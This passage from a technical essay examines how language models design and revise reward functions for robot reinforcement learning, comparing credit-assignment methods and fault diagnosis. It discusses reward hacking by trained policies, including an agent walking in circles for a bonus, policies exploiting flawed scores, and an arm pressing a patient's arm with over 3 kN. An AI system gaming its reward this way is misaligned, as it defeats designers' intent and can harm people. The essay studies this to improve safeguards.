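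The upright bonus never changes, so Eureka's flat-component rule allows the language model to discard it. At the start of training, the other components add up to 0.02 + 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.28 per step. Without the bonus, a robot that can't yet walk loses less by falling sooner, so the policy learns to fall at once and never learns to walk, which would earn 1.5 per step.

The bonus for staying upright looks flat because the record averages it per step. Falling ends the episode, so the robot is upright on every recorded step. The total bonus per episode rises from 40 to 460, which readers could calculate from the episode lengths. Logging totals instead of averages would show this increase directly, but it would also show the effort penalty growing from −24 to −184 even though the robot was moving more efficiently.

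The leg penalty is zero throughout because this run started from a policy saved in an earlier round, as runs in RDA can, and that policy had already learned to keep the robot's legs apart. The penalty is working in this case, but a harmful penalty can produce the same record if the policy keeps it near zero by not attempting the task.

### Flat components in MLREF

MLREF's correlation credit is undefined for a module whose value never changes, and for every module when the success rate stays at zero. Liu and colleagues say that MLREF splits the credit equally when every module's LLM credit is zero, but they give no rule for a constant module. In most numerical software the calculation returns "not a number", which the softmax would then spread to every module, so the program presumably substitutes some default.

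If the default is zero, the upright bonus gets less than 1% of the correlation credit in this example, ignoring the moving averages. The language model's half of the credit could correct this, but its prompts also favor modules whose values change. The prompt for choosing weights recommends modules whose values "changed a lot during training", and the prompt for improving the pool suggests rescaling or removing flat ones.

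MLREF's rollback offers some protection. Its language model also compares the failed run with the best earlier one, which is more like an experiment than reading a single record is. But changing one module's credit also shifts the weights of the others, so the comparison rarely isolates one component.

### Removing components and retraining

The direct test is to remove one component, train again and compare task scores. Doing this for each of K components takes K further runs, while testing every combination takes 2^K − 1 further runs. For five components, that is 5 further runs compared with 31.

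| Test | One run per version | Five seeds per version |
|---|---|---|
| Log the original reward | 1 | 5 |
| Also remove each component in turn | 6 | 30 |
| Train on every combination | 32 | 160 |

Eureka's budget of 80 training runs would cover removal tests on only 13 rewards, at six runs per reward with no repeated seeds. Repeats are often necessary. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 points, a designer needs about 16 runs per version to detect a 20-point drop reliably, by the rule of thumb used earlier. Testing six versions would then take 96 runs, more than Eureka's entire search.

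A removal test on a small set of questions can miss a component's effect. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a reward that guides a language model's reflection without training the model. Accuracy on 100 reasoning questions was 73% with the full reward, and 75%, 71% and 71% with a different component removed each time. The paper concludes that no component is individually essential. But the confidence interval around the 73% extends almost nine points each way, so the test could easily have missed a drop of five points.

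Removing several components together takes less compute but gives a less specific result. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent with a five-component reward, and reports that training collapsed when the reward was only F1, a measure of how well the answer matched. The other components evidently helped as a group, but this comparison can't show which of them mattered.

Even a clear result applies only to the component at its current weight. If removing a component raises the score, the component may be harmful or its weight may just be too large. In the grid world of Singh, Lewis and Barto, penalising thirst helped only within a narrow range of weights, so a removal test at the wrong weight would have led a designer to discard a useful component.

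### Sharing credit between substitutes

Removal tests also miss components that can replace one another. Suppose a walking reward has a speed term and two bonuses, one for being upright and one for keeping the head high. Either bonus is enough to keep the robot standing, so the score is 0.9 when the reward includes the speed term and at least one bonus, and 0 otherwise. Removing either bonus alone leaves the score at 0.9, so both look useless, but removing both makes the robot fall.

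Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging over all combinations. Let F(S) be the score of a policy trained only on the components in S. The credit for component k is

φₖ = Σ_S [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] · [ F(S ∪ {k}) − F(S) ], over every S that leaves out k

A component's credit equals the average change in score when the designer adds it, taken over every order of adding the components one by one. Three components have six possible orders. Speed raises the score by 0.9 in the four orders where it isn't first, so its credit is 4 × 0.9/6 = 0.6. The upright bonus raises the score by 0.9 only in the order speed, upright, head height, so its credit is 0.9/6 = 0.15. The head height bonus gets the same credit. The three credits add up to the full score of 0.9.

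Someone deciding whether to delete one bonus needs the removal test, which correctly shows that deleting one is safe. The Shapley value is more useful for deciding which components to keep for later rewards, where the substitute may be absent.

Researchers have used Shapley values to assign credit in language model training, but to pieces of text rather than to reward components. *SCAR* (2025) gives each unit of a generated answer its Shapley value as an extra reward. *SAVOIR* (2026) does the same for an agent's utterances in a social conversation. In its ablation, the agent scored 4.2% higher on reaching its goals with Shapley credit than with credit assigned by a language model. This supports calculating credit rather than asking a model to judge it. However, *SAVOIR* can value a set of utterances by simulating how the conversation continues, while valuing a set of reward components takes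 a full training run.

### A value estimate for each component

A cheaper approach is to have the learning algorithm predict each component's future total separately. Because the reward is a sum, so is Q(s,a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s:

Q(s,a) = Σₖ wₖ · Qₖ(s,a)

The Qₖ must all describe the same policy for this to hold. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, gave each component its own estimate in order to speed up learning. The method, HRA, did much better than a standard algorithm with the same network on a fruit-collecting task, and exceeded human performance on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. But each HRA estimate assumes that the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that one component:

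target for Qₖ = rₖ + γ · max over a′ of Qₖ(s′,a′)

Adding such estimates can count rewards from incompatible futures. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, describes a case in a small grid world. An agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15, and taking it would end the episode. Under HRA, the agent walked into a wall until time ran out, and got neither the treasure nor any gold. The treasure estimate for hitting the wall was only slightly below 15, since the agent could still take the treasure on the next step. The gold estimate was for a future in which the agent collected gold instead. The two estimates added up to more than 15, so hitting the wall had a higher total than taking the treasure.

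Juozapaitis and colleagues used a different update, which they call drQ. It first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total over all components, and then uses that action for every estimate:

target for Qₖ = rₖ + γ · Qₖ(s′,a⁺)

They proved that, when a table stores the values, the estimates converge to the correct component values of the best policy. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same correction to HRA for a walking robot.

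These estimates come from a single training run, but adding them can make an algorithm perform worse. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added them to a standard algorithm for continuous control. A simple version performed significantly worse than the original across eight environments and needed two further changes to match it.

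### What a value shows about one decision

To explain why a policy prefers one action to another, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the other action's value from the preferred action's value for each reward component. They then look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, which they call a minimal sufficient explanation.

In the walking example, suppose the robot stumbles and can either recover its balance or let itself fall. Recovering gives it about 30 more steps early in training and about 300 late in training. The table shows these step counts multiplied by the averages in the record, ignoring discounting.

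| Gain from recovering | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | +0.6 | +300 |
| Posture | +9 | +270 |
| Upright bonus | +30 | +300 |
| Effort penalty | −18 | −120 |
| Leg penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +21.6 | +750 |
| Total without the upright bonus | −8.4 | +450 |

Early in training, the upright bonus is the only component that alone outweighs the effort penalty, and without it the policy would learn to fall. The record lists the bonus only as 1.00 per step, which doesn't show this effect. Late in training, the policy would recover its balance even without the bonus, so a designer who examined only the finished policy would conclude that the bonus was unnecessary, even though a new policy trained without it fails.

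MacGlashan and colleagues state this limitation themselves: component values describe the current policy and don't predict what retraining under different weights would produce. Their measure of a component's influence estimates how much the next update to an action would change if the component were missing:

influence of k = λ · ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ₖ‖

Here λ is a step size, ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action and Q₋ₖ is the total without component k. Since Q and Q₋ₖ differ only by wₖQₖ, the influence is proportional to how steeply that component's value changes with the action. A component can supply a large share of the reward yet have almost no influence if the agent receives that reward whatever action it takes.

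MacGlashan and colleagues used this measure on a simulated two-legged robot that kept standing still on an obstacle course. Early in training, the penalty for falling dominated the robot's decisions, and the predicted reward for moving forward was near zero. A robot that stands still seldom falls, so an ordinary record could have shown a small penalty that looked harmless. The component values led them to suspect that the penalty was discouraging exploration. To test this, they trained again, gradually raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1. Over ten trials, the robot made significantly more forward progress early in training.

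Low influence can be as hard to interpret as a flat line, though. In a simulated Moon landing, several components never had much influence, and MacGlashan and colleagues note that these might be unnecessary or need more attention. On a similar task, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping terms for speed and distance determined nearly every decision, while the crash penalty hardly mattered. That could be a fault, but the policy landed safely, so the shaping may have worked as intended.

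Component estimates can also be wrong. Both groups found positive estimates for components that can only be negative, such as a penalty for crashing. Such errors are easy to spot because the component's correct sign is known, while a single combined value has no obvious correct sign.

### Component returns as input to a language model

Among recent systems, AHRS comes closest to giving a language model such values. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of it on six simulated robots. PPO learns a separate value for each component. Every 100 epochs, GPT-4o receives each component's average return and its recent history, then picks one of several formulas for setting the weights, which it wrote before training began.

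In the walking example, the return from the upright bonus would rise as episodes got longer, instead of staying flat. AHRS also gives every component a base weight of 0.5 before adding the calculated weight, which makes it hard for a flat component to drop out of the reward.

The table compares the total rewards of this system, ordinary PPO and two control versions. In one control, the program picks formulas at random, and in the other, GPT-4o sets the weights directly.

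| Task | Ordinary PPO | Random formula | GPT-4o sets weights | GPT-4o picks formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnymalTerrain | 22.26 | 22.61 | 23.01 | **23.64** |
| Ant | 9,503 | 9,302 | 9,281 | **10,118** |
| Shadow Hand | 7,000 | 6,817 | 7,100 | **7,642** |
| Quadcopter | 1,268 | 1,300 | 1,220 | **1,344** |
| Allegro Hand | 4,502 | 4,018 | 3,847 | **4,647** |
| Cassie | 1.55 | 1.58 | 1.62 | **1.67** |

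GPT-4o's choice of formula beat random choice on all six tasks. Part of AHRS's gain over PPO comes from an extra component that GPT-4o wrote, but a version without it still beat random choice on five tasks. When GPT-4o set the weights itself, it beat random choice on only three, which fits the view that language models are poor at setting numbers.

The experiment doesn't show that the component returns caused the result. GPT-4o might have picked equally good formulas from the task description alone, and frequent random switching could itself be harmful. A version in which GPT-4o chose without seeing the returns would separate these explanations. AHRS also gives GPT-4o only averages, not values for single decisions or results from tests that remove a component, and it changes all the weights at once, so even a long history wouldn't isolate the effect of one component.

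### Whether a good guess is enough

Defenders of component records can reply that Eureka doesn't need to identify causes. Ma and colleagues claim only that the record makes reward editing more targeted. The record only has to help the model find edits worth trying, because Eureka trains policies on the edited rewards in the next round and keeps the best reward. If the model drops the upright bonus and the robot falls, that reward scores zero and loses to any candidate that kept the bonus.

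This defence is weaker if the record misleads the model into dropping the bonus from all 16 candidates. Eureka's next prompt would then build on a reward without the bonus, and the model might never restore it. MLREF's rollback protects against this better.

The next run also tests the whole edit, not the explanation for it. If the model removes the posture component and doubles the speed weight in the same edit, you can't tell from a higher score which change helped. A designer who changes one component at a time tests a single removal or reweighting in each run, but makes slower progress.

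That extra work may not be worthwhile for finding one good reward, but it may be for a method that reuses its conclusions. In MLREF, a module that earned credit because its value rose alongside a useful module's can keep some of that credit in later rounds, after the useful module is gone.

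## Which faults the feedback can correct and which it cannot

A component record helps a designer only if the fault changes one of the logged values. Some faults in the reward change these values in a recognisable way. Other faults lie outside the reward, for example in the task score or in what the policy can observe. The record may then look normal or lead the designer to blame the wrong component.

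### Faults that leave a trace

| Fault | Trace in the record | Likely edit | What else can leave the same trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component has no usable slope | Its value hardly changes and the task score stays low | Make the formula less steep, or remove a condition that holds it at zero | A working bonus for staying upright, or a policy that can't observe what it needs |
| One component swamps the rest | It contributes many times more reward than the others, and only it improves | Lower its weight or flatten its formula | A large component that pays the same whatever the policy does |
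| A component has the wrong sign | It supplies more reward as the unwanted behaviour increases | Reverse the sign or use a decreasing function | A bonus that rises because a related behaviour is improving |
| The policy collects reward without succeeding | Total reward rises while the task score stays near zero | Pay the bonus once, or only for progress | A task with no working measure of success |

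Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, describe a reward with no usable slope. A four-legged robot had to keep its balance and stay near its starting point while random pushes hit it. An early version rewarded position only if the robot was upright. Such a reward might contain the term u · exp(−d), where u is the uprightness condition and d is the distance from the starting point. The slope of this term with respect to d is −u · exp(−d). When the robot tilted, u was zero and so was the slope, so moving back toward the starting point earned no extra reward. A later version dropped the condition, and success rose from 32% to 55%. The same revision also changed the robot's observations, so the reward may not explain the whole rise. The language model had no component record either, so a designer can evidently repair this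 fault without one.

Such conditions often have a purpose. RDA, for example, made the reward for moving a package conditional on hand contact to discourage leaning. Adding a condition to stop one wrong behaviour can leave the policy without guidance elsewhere, and removing it can bring the wrong behaviour back.

In the reward for Eureka's running humanoid, the velocity term swamped the posture term until GPT-4 flattened both.

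The rewards for Eureka's robot hand had two terms with the wrong sign or direction. GPT-4 corrected the distance term but left the spin penalty, which shrinks as the object spins faster. A log would make this penalty look successful, because it falls towards zero as the spinning gets worse, just as a correct penalty does when a policy learns to spin the object less. To find the mistake, a designer has to read the formula or log the speed itself.

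Wang and colleagues found an agent walking in circles to collect a bonus for forward steps, which is the clearest case of reward without success. The values of the individual reward components would have shown which term produced the reward, but their reward hacking warning needs only the total reward and the success rate.

### False alarms in locomotion

The reward hacking warning gave false alarms when Wang and colleagues applied it to two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks reward forward movement at every step and have no definition of success, so the software always reported a success rate of zero. The mean reward was around 2,000, above the warning's threshold of 0.5. The warning therefore appeared in every round, and the language model responded by removing shaping terms that had been helping.

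Wang and colleagues then switched off the warning for these tasks and compared the mean return in the first half of each probe, r₁, with that in the second half, r₂:

declining: r₂ < 0.9 · r₁

stagnated: |r₂ − r₁| < 0.05 · r₁

They also removed the success rate from the prompt and added advice on rewarding speed and stability. The table gives the final return averaged over six seeds for the return-trend version and ten for the others.

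| Robot | Default reward | One attempt | Revision with false alarms | Revision with return trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,040 | 2,215 |
| Hopper | 453 | 485 | 525 | 472 |

With the test off, the false warnings stopped, but returns did not reliably improve. HalfCheetah's return was about the same as with a single attempt and no revision, and Hopper's was lower than it had been with the false warnings. The standard deviations, between about 100 and 750, are larger than most of these differences.

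Hopper mainly needed longer training. With the default reward and 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000, its return reached 882, well above that of any revised reward. Neither kind of feedback could reveal this, because the prompt was only for a better reward.

The return-trend formulas also have problems. If the return improves from −100 to −95, the first formula classifies the change as a decline, because −95 is below the threshold of −90. Returns can easily be negative early in training, when the penalty for movement exceeds the reward for speed. A rising return can also come from a policy that exploits the reward.

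The original warning may also give false alarms on tasks with a proper success measure. Wang and colleagues suspect it did on KeyCorridor, where success rose from 71% to 100% when they removed it. But results on that task vary too much for three seeds to confirm this.

### When the task score is wrong

A designer who looks for cases where the reward is high but the agent fails assumes that the measure of success is correct. If that measure is wrong, the reward and the measured success can rise together while the behaviour gets no better.

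*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small study of this problem. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether the robot completed the task and, for most clips, whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. The clips included 67 policies trained to walk or crawl on HumanoidBench. Nine of these earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

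The reference reward for walking combines upright posture, forward speed and low effort, but doesn't specify a gait. To check that the learning algorithm wasn't just finding strange policies, the researchers wrote two fixed control programs with no learning. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the nine policies. The fault is therefore in the score, and a better diagnosis of the reward's components would not remove it.

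Unnatural movement isn't always a failure, since some designers only need the robot to arrive. The two raters agreed less about naturalness (rank correlation 0.54) than about completion (0.83). But on HumanoidBench, they gave the lowest naturalness rating 70 times out of 73. Of the 75 clips they considered mostly or fully complete across all the benchmarks, they considered 11 (15%) very unnatural.

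A more serious fault appeared in a policy for a simulated robot arm that scratched a patient's itch. The policy scored well on the reference reward, even though the robot at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, about the weight of 300 kg. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward in the same benchmark, which was meant to represent human preferences. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they were not enough to prevent this fault.

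A component record could miss this too. Suppose the arm presses with 2 N on 999 steps of an episode and with 3,000 N on one step. The average force is about 5 N. Eureka's record also lists a maximum, but this is the highest of these averages during training, so it would not reveal the dangerous step either. A log of the peak force in each episode would reveal it, but someone would have to think to include one.

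### When nobody has written a task score

Eureka writes rewards automatically but still needs a person to define good performance. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, call this its key limitation. A record of how much reward each component gave can't replace that definition, because it doesn't show whether the resulting behaviour is good.

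They also object to Eureka's use of source code, which may be unavailable for a real robot. Even available code can omit something important. In a later release of Eureka, the task score for the running ant and humanoid depends on a variable that does not appear in the observation code given to the language model. The model therefore can't directly connect the score it is meant to raise to the quantities in its prompt.

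Cardenoso and Caarls propose a system called LEARN-Opt, which starts from written descriptions of the robot and the task:

1. Write. A language model lists the available states and actions and writes eight rewards.
2. Train. The system trains a policy under each reward and records what the policies do.
3. Define. A language model proposes a measure of performance, then writes code to calculate it and to rank the policies. It repeats this process to produce three independent judges.
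4. Vote. Each judge picks its preferred reward, and the majority wins.
5. Revise. The language model receives the winning reward and its measured performance, and writes eight variations. The same three judges assess them in later rounds.

This replaces the human-written score. It doesn't add component credit, since the feedback consists of the reward code and the new performance measures.

The experiment compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano and ten searches per method. It also included a version of LEARN-Opt that used human-written measures instead of its own. Each cell below gives the score of the best search, then the average score across searches, tested on four new training seeds. Lower scores are better for the first two tasks.

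| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt, human measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, squared angle (× 0.001) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 | 3.38 / 6.88 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 | 7.49 / 7.01 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 | 5.14 / 4.53 |
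| Cabinet, share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 | 0.54 / 0.16 |

LEARN-Opt's best search beat Eureka's on three of the five tasks. But for all three methods, the average search was worse than the original reward on every task. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run several searches and keep the best result.

That advice is hard to follow without a task score. The best searches in the table are best according to human-written measures, which LEARN-Opt's intended users don't have. The averages are a better guide to what these users would get, and on average Eureka led on three tasks and LEARN-Opt on two.

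Human measures improved LEARN-Opt's average considerably for the quadcopter and the ant, made little difference for the humanoid and the cabinet, and worsened it for the cart and pole. So the system's own measures seem adequate for some tasks. But these tasks were easy to measure, since an instruction to make the ant "run forward as fast as possible" practically specifies the score. A fairer test would use behaviour that people recognise but can't readily measure, such as the humanlike jump in the ICPL experiments.

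### When the policy can't observe what it needs

A reward can depend on a quantity that the policy never observes. Suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and nothing the policy observes indicates which. Whichever way the policy turns first, it will be correct half the time, and a larger reward for turning the correct way won't change that. In the record, the turning component would level off at half its maximum, and a designer might waste many rounds adjusting its scale.

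Jaswal and colleagues therefore search over observations and rewards together. Their system, LIMEN, is one of the methods included in BIRD. It looks for the pair

(φ*, R*) = argmax E[ F(π trained on φ and R) ]

where φ is a program that turns the simulator's state into the policy's observations, and the average E is over random variation in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes both programs. In each of 30 rounds, the system trains policies on one new pair with three seeds. It keeps an archive of good pairs that differ in the number of observations and the complexity of the reward, so that the search doesn't keep refining a single design.

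Jaswal and colleagues also ran searches that changed only the observations or only the reward, to see whether both parts mattered. In a grid puzzle where an agent had to place one object next to another, changing only the reward gave 19% success, compared with 99% for changing both. On a harder puzzle with several rooms and an ordered series of goals, the figures were 1% and 85%. Their analysis of the same comparison gives 2% and 4% for the reward-only searches, still far below the results for changing both. On the first puzzle, changing only the observations also reached 99%, so the simple built-in reward was good enough.

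The default observation was a 7 × 7 view around the agent, in grids of 9 × 9 or 13 × 13. LIMEN's programs can read the whole simulator state, so they can report objects outside that view and calculate directions and distances. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information, which a real robot might not have.

For a robot arm that had to follow a moving target, the fault was in the reward. Changing only the observations gave 0%, changing only the reward gave 70%, and changing both gave 45%. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the joint search made the observations too complicated. The search is also unreliable on hard tasks. Of five repeated searches on the multi-room puzzle, two reached 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%.

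LIMEN changes the observations and checks whether the policy improves, rather than diagnosing a missing observation from a record. A person could do the same for any reward component that stays flat despite several revisions.

### When exploration or the robot's body is at fault

If a robot never reaches the drawer handle, the drawer component of the reward stays at zero, even if its formula would reward pulling correctly. The policy may need help finding the right movement. In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) provide a planned motion, a sequence of poses that the robot earns reward for following.

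In the RoboForge system, an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plans the motion, sets up the reward and trains a policy. If the policy fails, the agent compares the requested task, the planned motion, the policy's commands and the resulting movement. If the planned motion puts the robot off balance, it has to be replanned. When the plan is sound but the policy hasn't learned it, the reward may need different terms or weights. The agent can change the plan, the reward or both, and trains at most three policies per task.

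For example, a gorilla-shaped robot had to do a handstand. A reward-only baseline modelled on Eureka lifted the rear legs but then failed. With a fixed motion plan, the robot lost its balance as its legs swung outwards. RoboForge's final motion folded the legs inwards before the robot turned upside down, and the handstand succeeded.

People rated the videos from 19 tasks on four robots. Foot slip, for which lower is better, covers the walking tasks only.

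| Method | Average rating | Foot slip (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-only baseline | 2.10 | 0.121 |
| Fixed planned motion | 3.60 | 0.072 |
| RoboForge | 3.97 | 0.013 |

About four-fifths of RoboForge's lead in the ratings came from having a planned motion at all. Revising the motion and reward added the rest, although the fixed motion rated slightly higher on an ostrich-shaped robot. Revision made a larger difference to foot slip. The comparison shows that a good plan can achieve more than revising the reward alone. It is weaker evidence about Eureka itself, which depends on choosing from many candidates. If the baseline also had only three training runs, it had few candidates to choose from.

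RoboForge does not change the robot's body when a policy fails. Li and colleagues check the body separately before it is built, with 23 checks that cover colliding parts, screw holes and motor torque, among other things. A gorilla designed by GPT-6 Astra passed 15 of them, and one designed by the older GPT-5.5 passed four. People corrected the remaining faults in the GPT-6 Astra design before printing it. A lifting reward would stay flat if the motor were too weak to lift the robot or if the reward formula were badly scaled, so a designer would need to check the torque to know which fault was responsible.

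### Whether better credit makes reward hacking more likely

Feedback on reward components probably makes a policy less likely to exploit the reward without raising the task score, but more likely to raise the task score without doing what the designer wanted.

There is direct evidence, from a single case, that feedback can stop a policy from exploiting its reward. In Wang and colleagues' DoorKey example, success rose sharply after the model replaced a reward for holding the key with one for progress. The feedback contained no component values. Including them could plausibly make such repairs faster or more reliable, but the example doesn't test this.

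The danger of exploiting the score is so far supported more by argument than by evidence. Suppose 1% of candidate rewards produce a policy that exploits a flawed score, and that these policies score higher than any policy that does the task as intended. The chance of finding such a policy is about 8% in a search of eight rewards and 55% in a search of 80. If better feedback doubles the rate to 2%, the chance with 80 rewards rises to 80%. Once the search finds an exploit, the selection rule will keep it, because it selects by score alone.

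BIRD's human study supports part of this argument. Policies with high scores behaved unnaturally or harmfully, and no method was consistently both successful and natural on HumanoidBench or the assistance tasks. The researchers also hypothesize that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as reward search improves, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or feedback. They did not measure whether stronger searches, or searches with component feedback, produce more unnatural behaviour at the same score.

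The danger also depends on how much component feedback helps the search. BIRD's ablation showed no clear benefit from it, and feedback that barely improves the search can't make it exploit a bad score much faster. Using more candidates or a stronger language model could be a greater risk.

Designers can reduce the risk by keeping some measurements, such as the peak force on a patient's arm, out of both the reward and the selection rule. If the search starts selecting on that measurement, policies may learn to exploit it too, so at least one check should stay separate. To test whether component credit increases the risk, researchers could run the same search with and without the record, then have people compare equally scored policies without knowing which version produced each.
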